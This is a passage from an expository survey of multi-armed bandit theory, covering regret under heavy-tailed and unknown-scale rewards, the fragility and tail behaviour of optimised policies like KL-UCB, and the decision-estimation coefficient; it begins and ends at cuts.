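An algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret without knowing the scale of the rewards if it knows the shape of their distributions. If all rewards are normal, for example, it can estimate the tails from ordinary rewards. According to the results that Lattimore collects, not knowing the variance raises the best possible regret per inferior arm from 2σ²/Δ to 2Δ/log(1 + Δ²/σ²) times log n. With σ = 1 and a gap of 0.1, these factors are 20 and 20.1, so not knowing the variance barely increases regret. With a gap of 10, they are 0.2 and 4.3, because a few samples that lie close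 together are weak evidence of a small variance.

Lattimore's own condition does not fix the shape. It requires a known bound κ on the kurtosis of every arm,

E(X − μ)⁴ / (E(X − μ)²)²,

which measures how prone a distribution is to outliers and does not change when one rescales or shifts the rewards. It is 1.8 for a uniform distribution, 3 for a normal one and 9 for an exponential one. An arm that pays a jackpot with probability 0.001 and otherwise nothing has a kurtosis of 998, whatever the jackpot is worth. A bound of κ thus excludes jackpots much rarer than 1/κ.

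Lattimore's policy uses medians of means to estimate both the mean and the variance of each arm, and its regret is at most a constant times

Σ Δ_k ( κ − 1 + σ_k²/Δ_k² ) log n

in the long run. The term with κ pays for looking for jackpots, and the other is the usual cost of separating two means. A lower bound shows that both are needed, up to constants, for arms well inside the class. Hadiji and Stoltz object that bounded rewards can have arbitrarily high kurtosis, and they consider an unknown range the more natural assumption. An advertisement that one visitor in 10,000 clicks has a kurtosis of about 10,000, so the objection has some force in the standard application.

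Genalti and colleagues use a condition that involves no number at all. It comes from work on losses by Huang and colleagues in 2022 and concerns only the best arm, whose reward X must satisfy

E[ X · 1{|X| > M} ] ≤ 0 for every M ≥ 0,

where 1{|X| > M} is 1 if |X| exceeds M and 0 otherwise. Cutting off the largest rewards can then only raise the best arm's mean. A truncated mean plus a bonus based on the observed variance is therefore a safe upper estimate, with no need for u or ε. Their policy, AdaR-UCB, uses half of each arm's rewards to choose the truncation threshold and half to estimate the mean. Its regret is at most

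Σ [ ( 120 (u/Δ_k)^(1/ε) + 24Δ_k/P(X_k ≠ 0) ) log(n/2) + 20Δ_k ],

where X_k is a reward from arm k. Apart from the second term, this has the same order as the bound of Bubeck and colleagues, whose policy has to know u and ε.

The condition is stronger than it looks because, with M = 0, it requires the best mean to be zero or negative. It therefore suits costs much better than profits. A designer who knows an upper limit on the rewards can always meet the condition by subtracting that limit from every reward, although this increases u. Without a known limit, there is no obvious way to choose what to subtract.

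Kurtosis bounds, the sign condition and symmetry, which other authors had used, cover different distributions. Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, looked for what they have in common. Take any set of rewards with total probability p, and suppose that the player has not seen any of them yet. Let b be the amount that these rewards add to the mean, E[(X − μ) · 1{X in the set}], and let v be 1 − p times the variance of the other rewards. The distribution is visible, with constants a and q, if

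b ≤ a √(pv) for every such set with p ≤ q.

After about 1/p plays, the set has typically not come up, and the standard error of the average is roughly √(pv). Visibility means the unseen part of the mean is at most a few standard errors, so a bonus based on the observed spread can cover it.

An arm that pays 0 except for a rare jackpot is not visible, because its ordinary rewards have no spread, so v is zero while b is positive. Pareto distributions, a standard model for incomes and insurance losses, also produce rare, enormous values, but they produce many fairly large ones too, so the player has warning. Do and Nguyen show that Pareto rewards are visible as long as the tails are not too close to having an infinite mean, and that symmetric distributions are also visible. A kurtosis bound of κ implies visibility with a = √1.5 and q = 1/(4κ), by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

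Only the best arm has to be visible. If it is, and the policy knows a and q, then Do and Nguyen's VT-UCB has logarithmic regret even if the other arms have nothing more than a finite mean. They also proved a converse. Suppose that whenever the best arm pays a constant amount, a policy plays an inferior arm with standard deviation σ at most

( C₀ + (C₁σ/Δ)² ) log n

times on average, with the same C₀ and C₁ everywhere. Then for every distribution that is not visible with a = 4C₁ and q = min(1/2, 1/(8C₀)), there is an environment in which it is the best arm and the policy's regret grows like a power of n. The proof compares this arm with a duller one that pays only the ordinary rewards. The policy has to give up on the dull arm fairly quickly, and with the jackpots still unseen it gives up on the good arm too.

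This is a nearly complete description of which distributions allow logarithmic regret, but the policy is far from practical. Even with a = 0, the main term in the bound on plays of an inferior arm is about 15 million times (σ/Δ)² log n. When σ = Δ, this term is larger than n, the number of rounds, until n reaches about 300 million.

Logarithmic regret can also have an unavoidably enormous constant factor. In one of Do and Nguyen's examples, the best arm always gives a reward of 0. The other arm gives about 0.54 nine times out of ten, but rare, very large losses bring its mean down to −Δ. When Δ is small, every policy with logarithmic regret over the class has regret of at least roughly (0.74/Δ) e^(0.27/Δ) log n in this example, which is about 5 × 10¹³ log n for Δ = 0.01.

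If the designer does not know the constants a and q, no policy has logarithmic regret in every environment with a visible best arm. A policy that lets its assumed constants grow slowly over the run, as R-UCB does with f, has regret within a slowly growing factor of logarithmic.

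## How minimising average regret makes an algorithm fragile (2021 to 2026)

Since 1985, much bandit research has sought policies whose expected regret matches Lai and Robbins's lower bound, including its constant. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (preprint 2021, journal version 2024), Lin Fan and Peter Glynn call these policies optimised and study how their regret varies from run to run. An optimised policy explores only enough to keep its average regret logarithmic. Fan and Glynn proved that large regret under such a policy is about as likely as a logarithmic average allows. They also proved that if rewards are slightly noisier than the designer assumed, even average regret can grow like a power of n.

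### A tail of roughly 1/x

Their main theorem covers one-parameter exponential families, such as the Bernoulli distributions or the normal distributions with a known variance. A policy is optimised if, in every environment and for every inferior arm k,

E_θ[T_k(n)] / log n → 1 / KL(ν_k, ν∗).

Number the arms from best to worst. If the family also has a property called discrimination equivalence (normal distributions have it, Bernoulli distributions do not), then for any γ between 0 and 1

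log P_θ( T_2(n) > x ) / log x → −1

uniformly for x from n^γ to (1 − γ)n. The probability that regret exceeds x is therefore roughly 1/x, where "roughly" allows for factors such as log x that grow more slowly than any power.

The upper bound on the tail follows from Markov's inequality. If the policy plays arm 2 about C log n times on average, the probability that it plays arm 2 more than x times is at most about C(log n)/x. The tail therefore cannot be heavier than 1/x, and the theorem shows that it cannot be lighter either. Minimising the average does little to prevent such a heavy tail, because a loss of order n that happens about once in n runs hardly changes the average.

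It changes the higher moments a great deal. Fan and Glynn show that the average of T_2(n)^(1+δ) grows at least roughly like n^δ for every δ > 0, so the standard deviation of regret grows at least roughly like √n. When n is large, almost all of the variance comes from rare failures, so typical runs vary much less. For two normal arms with variance 1 and a gap of 0.1, a central limit theorem from their companion paper approximates the regret after a million rounds by a normal distribution with mean 276 and standard deviation 105.

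### The proof for two normal arms

Let both arms have variance σ², and let arm 1 be better by Δ. The proof compares this environment θ with an environment θ′ in which arm 1 has a lower mean and is worse than arm 2 by some b > 0.

In θ′, an optimised policy plays arm 1 about (2σ²/b²) log n times and arm 2 in all other rounds. This is true of nearly every run, not only on average. By the lower bound, almost no run has noticeably fewer plays of arm 1, so for the average to be right, almost none can have noticeably more. Each reward from arm 1 in θ′ also makes the record less likely in θ than in θ′, by a factor whose logarithm averages (Δ + b)²/(2σ²). Over all the plays of arm 1, the factor is about

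exp( −(2σ²/b²) log n · (Δ + b)²/(2σ²) ) = n^(−(1 + Δ/b)²).

In θ, where arm 1 is best, the policy therefore gives nearly all n rounds to arm 2 with at least about this probability. The proof can use any b. For Δ = 0.1, the exponent is 4 with b = 0.1, 1.21 with b = 1 and 1.02 with b = 10, and it tends to 1 as b grows. Markov's inequality rules out anything below 1. For regret levels x smaller than n, one applies the same argument at a round slightly later than x, since pull counts never go down. (This last step needs an anytime policy.)

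One bad reward can be enough to cause such a failure. KL-UCB, a standard optimised policy, plays the arm with the highest mean that its rewards so far leave plausible. For normal rewards its index is

(average reward of arm k so far) + √(2σ² log t / T_k),

which for σ = 1 is the index of UCB1. Suppose the means are 0.1 and 0, the variance is 1, and the first reward from arm 1 is −4.3. Since √(2 log 10,000) is 4.29, the index of arm 1 stays below 0 for the first 10,000 rounds. Arm 2's index is usually above 0, so the policy plays arm 2 almost all of that time. A first reward this low has a probability of about one in 180,000. In general, a first reward that keeps the policy away from arm 1 for t rounds has to be about √(2 log t) standard deviations too low, and a normal variable falls that far with probability roughly e^(−log t), or 1/t.

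Large regret almost always comes from underrating the better arm, arm 1. On the order of log n low rewards are enough to make arm 1 look inferior, whereas arm 2 would need on the order of n unusually high rewards to look best throughout, which is exponentially unlikely. Fan and Glynn prove that in runs with large regret, the average reward of arm 2 is almost always close to its true mean.

### Reward distributions with lighter tails

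For other exponential families, the same proof gives a tail no lighter than x^(−c), where c is the infimum, over all means z below μ_2, of

KL(z, μ_1) / KL(z, μ_2).

Here KL(z, μ) is the divergence between the members of the family with means z and μ. The denominator determines how many plays the policy makes before it drops an arm that appears to have mean z. The numerator measures how unlikely each of those plays is if the arm's true mean is μ_1. The ratio is always above 1. Discrimination equivalence is the condition that c equals 1 for every pair of means.

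With two coins that pay 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5, no single reward can be disastrous, because the lowest is 0. KL-UCB drops the better coin for t rounds only after a run of about (log t)/log 2 zeros, which is 13 for t = 10,000. Such a run has probability 0.4^((log t)/log 2) = t^(−1.32). The tail of the regret distribution is therefore about x^(−1.32), lighter than 1/x but still heavy. Fan and Glynn proved that KL-UCB attains the exponent c exactly and checked this in simulations, with eight million runs for each pair of coins. When the worse coin has mean 0.4 and the better coin has mean 0.475, 0.5 or 0.525, the formula gives exponents of −1.26, −1.36 and −1.46 respectively. The simulated tails approached these values within a few thousand rounds.

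Whether a family is discrimination equivalent depends on its lowest rewards. If rewards have a lower limit, the family has the property exactly when no distribution puts positive probability on the limit itself. If they have no lower limit, it is enough that very low rewards are rarer than under any exponential distribution. Even without the property, c approaches 1 as the two means approach each other. For coins with means 0.51 and 0.5, c is 1.03.

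Making the class larger does not necessarily change the exponent. If the designer knows that rewards are normal but knows neither the mean nor the variance, c is again 1. However, the typical failure now starts with the best arm giving a few nearly identical rewards slightly below the mean of arm 2, rather than extremely low ones. The policy then estimates a tiny variance and treats these few rewards as strong evidence against the arm.

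Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, study nonparametric classes. Their policy generalises KL-UCB by computing each index over the whole class. They prove that it attains the Burnetas–Katehakis lower bound in a wide range of classes, and that its tail is then at most roughly 1/x. For the second-best arm and x of order n^γ, this upper bound adds nothing to Markov's inequality. It is new for smaller x, down to slightly more than log n, and for lower-ranked arms. For instance, the policy plays the third-best arm more than x times with probability at most roughly 1/x², because both better arms must look bad at once.

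Panda and Agrawal also show that two standard classes are not discrimination equivalent, namely all distributions on a known interval and all distributions with a known bound on a moment of order above 1. Their example in the second class is a best arm whose reward is always 1, so it cannot have an unlucky start. The lower bound therefore does not imply a 1/x tail for these classes, but the general upper bound is still 1/x, and they leave the gap open. They close it for rewards from a known finite set, such as ratings from one to five stars. For such rewards, the tail exponent is exactly the infimum of the corresponding ratio of divergences, so a policy optimised for average regret can still have a tail lighter than 1/x.

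### Wrong variance and correlated rewards

A tail of 1/x is a borderline case. If it were x^(−c) with c below 1, a loss of order n would have a probability of order n^(−c), and the average regret would be at least of order n^(1−c). Fan and Glynn show that a small mistake about the variance is enough to cross this line. Let KL-UCB assume normal rewards with variance σ² when the true variance is σ₀². For two arms,

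log P_θ( T_2(n) > x ) / log x → −σ²/σ₀²

uniformly for x from (log n)^(1+γ) to (1 − γ)n. When σ₀² is larger than σ², the average number of wrong plays therefore grows at least roughly like n^(1−σ²/σ₀²). The exponent is the same for every gap between the means.

Suppose the true variance is twice the assumed one. The tail of the regret distribution is then roughly 1/√x, and average regret grows at least roughly as fast as √n, rather than log n. In the example with means 0.1 and 0, the first reward from arm 1 must still be −4.3 or lower to stop the policy from playing that arm again for 10,000 rounds. That reward is now only 3.1 true standard deviations below the mean, so the probability of one that low rises from one in 180,000 to about one in 1,050.

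Growth as a power of n can take a long time to show in the average. In this example, KL-UCB's typical number of wrong plays is 200 log n, which is about 2,760 at a million rounds, when √n is only 1,000. At 10¹² rounds, 200 log n is about 5,500 and √n is a million. If the true variance is 10% too high, the average grows at least like n^0.09, which does not exceed log n until n is about 5 × 10¹⁷. The policy is then inconsistent in theory, but such a small error would be hard to notice in practice.

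Fan and Glynn simulated a policy that assumed a variance of 1 on arms with true variances from 1 to 4, using a gap of 0.1 and two million runs for each variance. They recorded how often the worse arm took at least 80% of the n rounds. This frequency fell as a power of n, with an exponent that approached −1/σ₀² as predicted, where σ₀² is the true variance. With a true variance of 4, regret therefore grows roughly like n^(3/4). Ashutosh and colleagues had shown that an algorithm with logarithmic regret must do badly in some environment if the class is large enough. Fan and Glynn's result identifies such environments, which include every pair of normal arms with a larger variance than the policy assumes.

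Getting the distribution of each reward right is not enough if successive rewards are correlated. Fan and Glynn consider arms on which each reward equals a constant, plus β times the arm's previous reward, plus fresh normal noise, with β between 0 and 1. For simplicity, an arm's rewards move forward only when the policy plays it. Even if KL-UCB assumes the correct variance for a single reward, the tail is at least roughly

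x^(−(1−β)/(1+β)).

Correlated rewards average out more slowly. The variance of a long average is (1 + β)/(1 − β) times what it would be for independent rewards, so a correlation of 1/3 is as harmful as doubling the variance. A first reward of −4.3 is no more likely than before, but a bad reward now tends to be followed by others. In simulations with β up to 0.9, the tails came close to this formula, although the proof gives only a lower bound.

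Coin-flip arms have some margin for error because their exponent starts below −1. Fan and Glynn computed exponents for a best arm that gives a reward of 1 in 80% of its plays in the long run, but whose chance of giving a 1 depends on whether the previous reward was 0 or 1.

| Chance of a 1 after a 0 | Chance of a 1 after a 1 | Gap 0.12 | Gap 0.08 | Gap 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.41 | −1.26 | −1.13 |
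| 0.7 | 0.825 | −1.06 | −0.95 | −0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | −0.80 | −0.72 | −0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | −0.61 | −0.54 | −0.49 |

An exponent above −1 means average regret grows like a power of n. In the second row, a correlation of only 0.125 between successive rewards is already enough to put the exponent above −1 for two of the three gaps.

### More exploration and its price

The simplest repair is to explore more. Fan and Glynn replace log t in KL-UCB's index with (1 + b) log t for some b > 0. If the model is correct, the regret tail is then at most roughly x^(−(1+b)). Regret also stays logarithmic if the true variance is up to 1 + b times the assumed σ², or if rewards from a finite set are moderately correlated, but average regret is 1 + b times as large. With a gap of 0.1 and variance 1, b = 1 raises the regret from 20 log n to 40 log n and protects against a doubled variance, which could otherwise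 cause regret of order √n. This seems worthwhile unless the designer is very sure of the variance.

In simulations with 40 million runs and 7,000 rounds, b = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 gave tail exponents close to −1, −1.25, −1.5 and −1.75. Another experiment used the correlated normal rewards, for which there is no proof that the repair works. With exploration multiplied by 1.1(1 + β)/(1 − β), the exponent was close to the target of −1.1 for every β tested. At the largest, β = 0.45, the multiplier was 2.9.

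UCB1 happens to have a large safety margin of this kind, because it is KL-UCB for normal rewards with variance 1, and rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4. For coins with means 0.6 and 0.5, Fan and Glynn's formula for mismatched models gives UCB1 a tail exponent of about −6.9, compared with −1.32 for KL-UCB designed for coins. But UCB1's long-run regret is 20 log n, about four times the optimal 4.9 log n.

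The extra regret is unavoidable. Let f be a function that grows at least as fast as log n but more slowly than n. Fan and Glynn proved that if a policy plays each inferior arm more than n/K times with probability at most about e^(−f(n)), in every environment of a class, then

lim inf E_θ[T_k(n)] / f(n) ≥ 1 / KL_inf(ν_k, μ∗).

With f(n) = log n, this is the Lai and Robbins bound, because consistency and Markov's inequality give a failure probability of about 1/n. A failure probability of 1/n² requires twice as many plays, and one of e^(−√n) requires order √n plays. KL-UCB with f(t) in place of log t attains this trade-off exactly in exponential families if f grows more slowly than every positive power of t.

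None of this conflicts with Salomon and Audibert's theorem, because even at x = (log n)², well above the theorem's threshold, a tail of x^(−(1+b)) shrinks only as a power of 1/log n.

### Exponentially small tails

In *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design for Online Learning* (2022), Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu looked for a light-tailed policy, meaning one whose probability of regret above cn is at most exp(−Cn^β) in every environment, for some β > 0. They first proved, using Fan and Glynn's change-of-measure argument, that no consistent policy is light-tailed. If a policy's regret is logarithmic in every environment, its worst-case probability of regret above cn is at least some power of 1/n.

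They therefore give up consistency but keep worst-case regret of order √n, up to logarithmic factors. Their policy knows n and changes only the bonus. After s plays of an arm, the usual bonus and theirs are

σ√(η log n / s) and σ√(η n log n) / s,

where η is a tuning constant. The new bonus is √(n/s) times as large, so the policy explores far more at the beginning, but the bonus then shrinks faster.

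The difference is easiest to see with two arms and a policy that plays both equally often until one average leads by more than twice the bonus, then drops the other arm. After s plays of each, it wrongly drops the better arm only if the difference between the averages is off by Δ plus twice the bonus. For normal or similarly light-tailed noise, this has probability at most exp(−s(Δ + 2 · bonus)²/(4σ²)). If twice the bonus is c/√s, then

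s(Δ + c/√s)² = Δ²s + 2Δc√s + c² ≥ c².

Since c² is of order log n, the bound is only a power of 1/n. If twice the bonus is c/s, then

s(Δ + c/s)² = Δ²s + 2Δc + c²/s ≥ 4Δc,

and c is now of order √(n log n), so the probability is exponentially small in Δ√(n log n).

Simchi-Levi and colleagues proved that a policy can keep the worst-case probability of regret above cn^α to at most exp(−Cn^(α−1/2)), for α above 1/2 and some constant C > 0. No policy with worst-case regret of order √n can improve the exponent α − 1/2. With K arms, the probability of regret above x is at most about exp(−Cx/(K√n)) for large x.

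When the gap is large, the new policy has much higher regret than UCB1. For n = 1,000,000, σ = 1, η = 4 and a gap of 1/4, it drops the worse arm after about 59,500 plays, for a regret of about 14,900. For rewards between 0 and 1 with the same gap, UCB1's regret is at most 443. The new policy makes sense where a large loss would be disastrous and regret of order √n is acceptable even in easy environments.

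Low worst-case regret can also make it unpredictable how often each arm is played. Wang, Ye and Zhong (2026), in *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that worst-case regret times the largest standard deviation of an arm's pull count is at least of order n^(3/2). If worst-case regret is of order √n, some arm's pull count therefore has a standard deviation of order n.

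### Forced exploration when the scale is unknown

All these repairs use a known variance or a known family of distributions. Without that knowledge, logarithmic regret is impossible, but R-UCB comes close by letting its bonus grow slightly faster than usual. *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood*, by Gupta and colleagues, studies whether a policy can also have a light tail in this setting.

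It starts from g-Forcing, a policy that Cowan and Katehakis published in 2020. The designer chooses a slowly growing function g. In round t, if any arm has been played fewer than g(t) times, g-Forcing plays one of the least-played arms. Otherwise, it plays the arm with the highest average reward. An unlucky start therefore can't make the policy abandon an arm permanently, whatever the scale of the rewards.

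The new policy, EL-F, keeps the forced plays but replaces the average with an index from empirical likelihood, a statistical method that reweights the observed data. Suppose an arm has given rewards X_1, ..., X_s. Giving them weights p_1, ..., p_s that sum to 1 changes their mean to Σ p_i X_i. The index is the largest mean one can reach this way subject to

−Σ log(s p_i) ≤ C,

where the designer fixes C, called the radius. With C = 0 all the weights must be equal, and EL-F is g-Forcing. With C = 3, an arm that has paid 0 once and 1 once has an index of 0.99. After fifty of each, the index is 0.62. If one multiplies all the rewards by 100, the index grows by the same factor, so the policy's choices do not change.

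The index cannot replace forced exploration, because an arm's index never exceeds the highest reward seen from that arm. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 200 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, while arm 2 always gives 1. In 99% of runs, the first reward from arm 1 is 0, and its index stays at 0 until it is played again. Without forced plays, the policy would never play arm 1 again and would lose an expected 1 per round forever.

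Gupta and colleagues prove three guarantees for EL-F, with any fixed radius.

- If all means are finite and g grows slowly enough, then R_n/g(n) tends to the sum of the gaps Δ_k in almost every run, where R_n is the pseudo-regret.
- If all rewards are sub-exponential and g grows faster than log t, the expected regret is at most g(n) ΣΔ_k plus a constant that depends on the environment.
- Under the same conditions, the probability that regret exceeds (g(n) + x) ΣΔ_k, with g(n) rounded up, is at most about (K − 1)C₀ x e^(−cg(x)), where C₀ and c are positive constants that depend on the environment.

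The first was already known for g-Forcing, but it does not bound the average or show how long a run must be before the limit is informative. The third gives a tail that falls faster than every power of 1/x. The 2011 theorem does not exclude this, because forced plays alone push the regret of EL-F above every fixed multiple of log n once n is large. EL-F therefore has no guarantee at the theorem's threshold. With g(t) = (log t)² and a threshold of twice the forced regret, the bound contains the factor e^(−c(2 log log n)²). This factor falls faster than every power of 1/log n but more slowly than every power of 1/n, as one would expect from the 2011 proof when the threshold is (log n)².

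For two normal arms with the same variance, and g growing more slowly than every power, Gupta and colleagues found the exact rate at which the probability of losing a fixed fraction of nΔ falls. It is about

exp( −g(n) Δ²/(2σ²) ).

The algorithm typically fails when the best arm looks worse by Δ over about g(n) forced plays. They also proved that no policy can have a faster rate if it keeps the average number of wrong plays to about g(n) in every such environment.

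The factor Δ²/(2σ²) makes the expression shrink very slowly when the gap is small. With σ = 1, a gap of 0.1 and g(n) = (log n)², it falls below 1/n only when n reaches about 10⁸⁷, and at a million rounds it is still about 0.4. By then EL-F has forced only 191 plays of each arm, whereas KL-UCB with the correct variance has played the worse arm about 2,760 times. So although EL-F has the lighter tail in theory, for small gaps it can fail far more often than KL-UCB in any run of realistic length.

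Experiments by Gupta and colleagues show the same problem. They ran each policy 1,024 times, for 10,000 rounds each time, with the schedules g₁(t) = (log t)(log log t)/K and g₂(t) = (log t)²/K. The table gives the regret for four exponential arms with means 5, 15, 25 and 40, and for five arms with rewards between 0 and 50 and means about 3.3 apart. RDS is an earlier policy that resamples past rewards at random.

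| Policy | Exponential arms, mean | Exponential arms, median | Close arms, mean | Close arms, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EL-F, g₁, radius 0 | 24,255 | 450 | 3,001 | 167 |
| EL-F, g₁, radius 3 | 7,672 | 660 | 765 | 210 |
| EL-F, g₂, radius 0 | 5,611 | 1,650 | 964 | 567 |
| EL-F, g₂, radius 3 | 2,607 | 1,695 | 614 | 573 |
| RDS | 2,018 | 1,810 | 754 | 743 |
| R-UCB, g₁ | 56,385 | 120 | 6,554 | 47 |

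R-UCB has by far the lowest median regret and by far the highest mean. On the exponential arms, a run that stays on the second-best arm loses about 150,000, so the median of 120 is a poor measure of the risk. The schedule suited R-UCB poorly here because the algorithm's bonus after one play never exceeded about 2.3, while the best arm's rewards had a standard deviation of 40.

With radius 0 and schedule g₁, EL-F has a median regret of 450, which is exactly the regret from playing each inferior arm six times, the minimum that g₁ forces in 10,000 rounds. Six exponential rewards often give a misleading estimate of an arm's mean, so the mean regret is much higher, at 24,255. Raising the radius to 3 lets the policy return sooner to an arm with few and variable rewards, which reduces the mean regret by two thirds. Gupta and colleagues proved that a positive radius never increases regret when there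 are two arms and the worse one gives a constant reward, but they have no general theory of when it helps. They recommend a radius of 3. On the exponential arms, RDS still had lower mean regret than every version of EL-F, although no one has analysed the regret tail of RDS.

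## Measuring how hard a whole class is in the worst case (2021 to 2026)

With K unrelated arms and n rounds, the hardest environments have a gap of about √(K/n). A policy can soon detect a much larger gap, and a much smaller one adds little regret even if the policy never finds the best arm. When the gap is about √(K/n), every policy has expected regret of order √(Kn) in some environment. This result takes the worst environment for a fixed n, whereas the Lai–Robbins bound fixes the environment and lets n grow.

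### Gaps too small to detect

Foster and Rakhlin prove this for normal rewards with variance 1 in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023). In their base environment, arm 1 has mean Δ and every other arm has mean 0. If a policy plays arm 1 in at most half the rounds on average, its regret is at least nΔ/2. Otherwise, it plays the other K − 1 arms at most n/2 times in total on average, so it plays one of them, arm j, at most n/(2(K − 1)) times on average.

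Raising the mean of arm j to 2Δ makes it the best arm. Only plays of arm j give evidence for telling the two environments apart, and each gives (2Δ)²/2 = 2Δ². The total is at most nΔ²/(K − 1), which is at most 1/32 for Δ = (1/8)√(K/n). By Pinsker's inequality, the share of rounds in which the policy plays arm j differs between the environments by at most 1/8. That share is therefore at most 5/8 in the new environment, and each of the remaining rounds loses at least Δ, so the regret is at least 3nΔ/8, or about 0.047√(Kn).

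Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give a lower bound of √(Kn)/20 on worst-case regret, which is about 16 for K = 10 arms and n = 10,000 rounds. Tsallis-INF guarantees regret of at most about 1,265 for the same K and n. The two bounds differ by a factor of about 80, but both grow as √(Kn), so the best achievable worst-case regret is of that order.

The hard environment in the proof depends on the policy, because the arm to improve is the one that the policy rarely plays. The only fact the proof uses about the policy is the average share of rounds that each arm gets. These shares determine both the regret and the evidence, so one can study a single probability distribution over the arms instead of a whole policy.

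### The decision-estimation coefficient

Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, turned this idea into a measure of difficulty for any class. They allow the player to see more than a reward after each choice, so ν_k now stands for the distribution of everything that the player sees after playing arm k. Let θ̂ be a reference environment, which one can think of as the current best guess. The decision-estimation coefficient is

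dec_γ(Θ, θ̂) = min_p max_{θ ∈ Θ} Σ_k p_k [ Δ_k(θ) − γ H²(ν_k, ν̂_k) ],

where p is a probability distribution over the arms, Δ_k(θ) is the gap of arm k in environment θ, and ν_k and ν̂_k are its distributions in θ and θ̂. H² is the squared Hellinger distance, Σ_x (√ν_k(x) − √ν̂_k(x))². It is close to a multiple of the KL divergence when two distributions are similar, but it never exceeds 2.

The player chooses an arm at random according to p, and an opponent then picks the worst environment in the class. The player's loss is the expected regret minus γ times a measure of how well the choice separates that environment from the reference, so γ sets how much regret a unit of information offsets. The coefficient is the smallest loss the player can guarantee.

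In the two-environment example, take the low environment as the reference and let q be the probability of playing arm 1. If the low environment is true, the player loses q/4 and gets no credit. If the high one is true, the loss minus the credit is (1 − q)/4 − 0.268γq, where 0.268 is the squared distance between arm 1's two distributions. The best q makes these two results equal, which gives q = 1/(2 + 1.07γ) and a coefficient of q/4. For γ = 10, the player tries arm 1 about once in 13 rounds and the coefficient is 0.02. If the high environment is the reference instead, the player can always play arm 1, and the coefficient is zero.

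Comparing whole distributions rather than means matters when rewards carry information that barely affects their mean. Foster and colleagues imagine K arms where the best arm's rewards encode its index in their late decimal places, so one play of that arm identifies it as the best. The worst-case regret is then of order K, however long the run, because an algorithm may have to try every arm once.

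### From estimates to decisions

The same definition yields an algorithm, called estimation-to-decisions or E2D. In each round it

1. computes an estimate θ̂ of the environment from all the data so far,
2. finds the distribution p that attains the minimum in dec_γ(Θ, θ̂),
3. draws an arm from p, plays it, and adds the result to the data.

For a finite class, the estimate can be the average of all the environments in Θ, each weighted by how probable it makes the data so far. This average does not have to belong to Θ.

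The regret bound takes only a few lines. The true environment is one of those that the opponent could pick, so in every round

expected regret ≤ dec_γ(Θ, θ̂) + γ · (squared distance between the true environment and θ̂, averaged over p).

Summing over the rounds leaves the total estimation error. Over the whole run, the weighted averages give the observed data at least 1/|Θ| times the probability that the true environment gives them, where |Θ| is the number of environments. Their total shortfall in log-likelihood is therefore at most log |Θ|. The average shortfall in a round is a KL divergence, which is never smaller than the squared Hellinger distance. Hence

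E_θ[R_n] ≤ n · dec_γ(Θ) + γ log |Θ|,

where dec_γ(Θ) is the largest coefficient over all references that are environments in Θ or averages of them. Both steps need the true environment to be in Θ.

For K unrelated arms, the coefficient is of order K/γ. An example shows that it cannot be smaller. In the reference, every arm gives reward 1 with probability 1/2, and environment i raises this probability to 1/2 + g for arm i alone. Averaged over the K environments, any choice of p has regret of at least g/2 and a credit of about γg²/K, because only playing arm i gives information about environment i. With g = K/(4γ), the difference is at least about K/(16γ).

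In the other direction, Foster and Rakhlin solve the problem exactly when the squared difference in means replaces H² and the means are unrestricted. The answer is (K − 1)/(4γ), and the best distribution is

p_k = 1/(λ + 4γ · estimated gap of arm k),

with λ chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. An arm that looks much worse gets few plays, since the estimate would have to be badly wrong for it to be the best. With two arms, an estimated gap of 1/4 and γ = 50, the worse-looking arm gets 2% of the plays. This rule, known as inverse gap weighting, is already in commercial use for problems with contexts.

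Estimating K unknown means adds an error of order K log n to the regret bound. With K/γ in the bound and the best choice of γ, the regret is then of order K√n, up to logarithmic factors, rather than √(Kn). But a player who only wants the best arm does not need all K means. Foster and colleagues assume the environment is drawn from a known prior distribution and average together all environments that have the same best arm. This leaves only K averages, which reduces the estimation error to log K and the regret to at most order √(Kn log K). A minimax theorem turns this into a guarantee for every environment. The theorem does not give an explicit algorithm, but Foster and others supplied one in 2022. For ten arms and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, K√n is 1,000, √(Kn log K) is 480 and √(Kn) is 316.

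### One costly arm that reveals the answer

Suppose one of 1,024 coins gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.51, and each of the others does so with probability 0.50. The player can learn which coin is better only by tossing them. Over a million tosses, the maximum possible regret is 10,000. By the argument above, every policy has regret of at least about 6,900 in some environment.

We can add an arm that always gives reward 0 but reveals the number of the best coin. This arm is never the best choice, and each play of it adds 0.51 to the regret. Optimistic policies therefore never play it, as with the code arms in Jun and Zhang's example, and neither does Thompson sampling.

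The coefficient includes the information gained from this arm. Suppose the player chooses the revealing arm with probability q and otherwise plays the coin to which the reference gives the most weight. If that is the true coin, the player loses 0.51q on average. If it is not, the reference gives the true coin a weight of at most 1/2, so the squared distance between the display and the reference's prediction is at least 2 − √2, or about 0.586. The resulting credit of 0.586γq offsets the loss of 0.01 from playing the wrong coin if q = 0.017/γ. The coefficient is then at most 0.0087/γ for any number of coins. With an estimation term of log 1,024 = 6.9, the regret bound for E2D is about 490 instead of several thousand.

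This is still a poor result, because a player who looks at the display once and follows it loses 0.51 in total. The basic version of E2D keeps incurring loss from looking at the display forever, because in every round it allows for all the environments in Θ, even those the data have ruled out. Foster and colleagues also describe a version that first discards environments that fit the data badly.

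Jun and Zhang's cheating code spreads the same information over log₂ K arms. Foster and Rakhlin show that its coefficient is of order (log₂ K)/γ, which gives regret of order √(n log₂ K · log |Θ|). They also show that a refinement of E2D reduces the regret to about log₂ K.

### Upper and lower bounds

The coefficient also limits every other algorithm. Foster and colleagues proved that for any policy there is an environment in Θ where, up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at least

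min( n · dec_γ(Θ), γ ),

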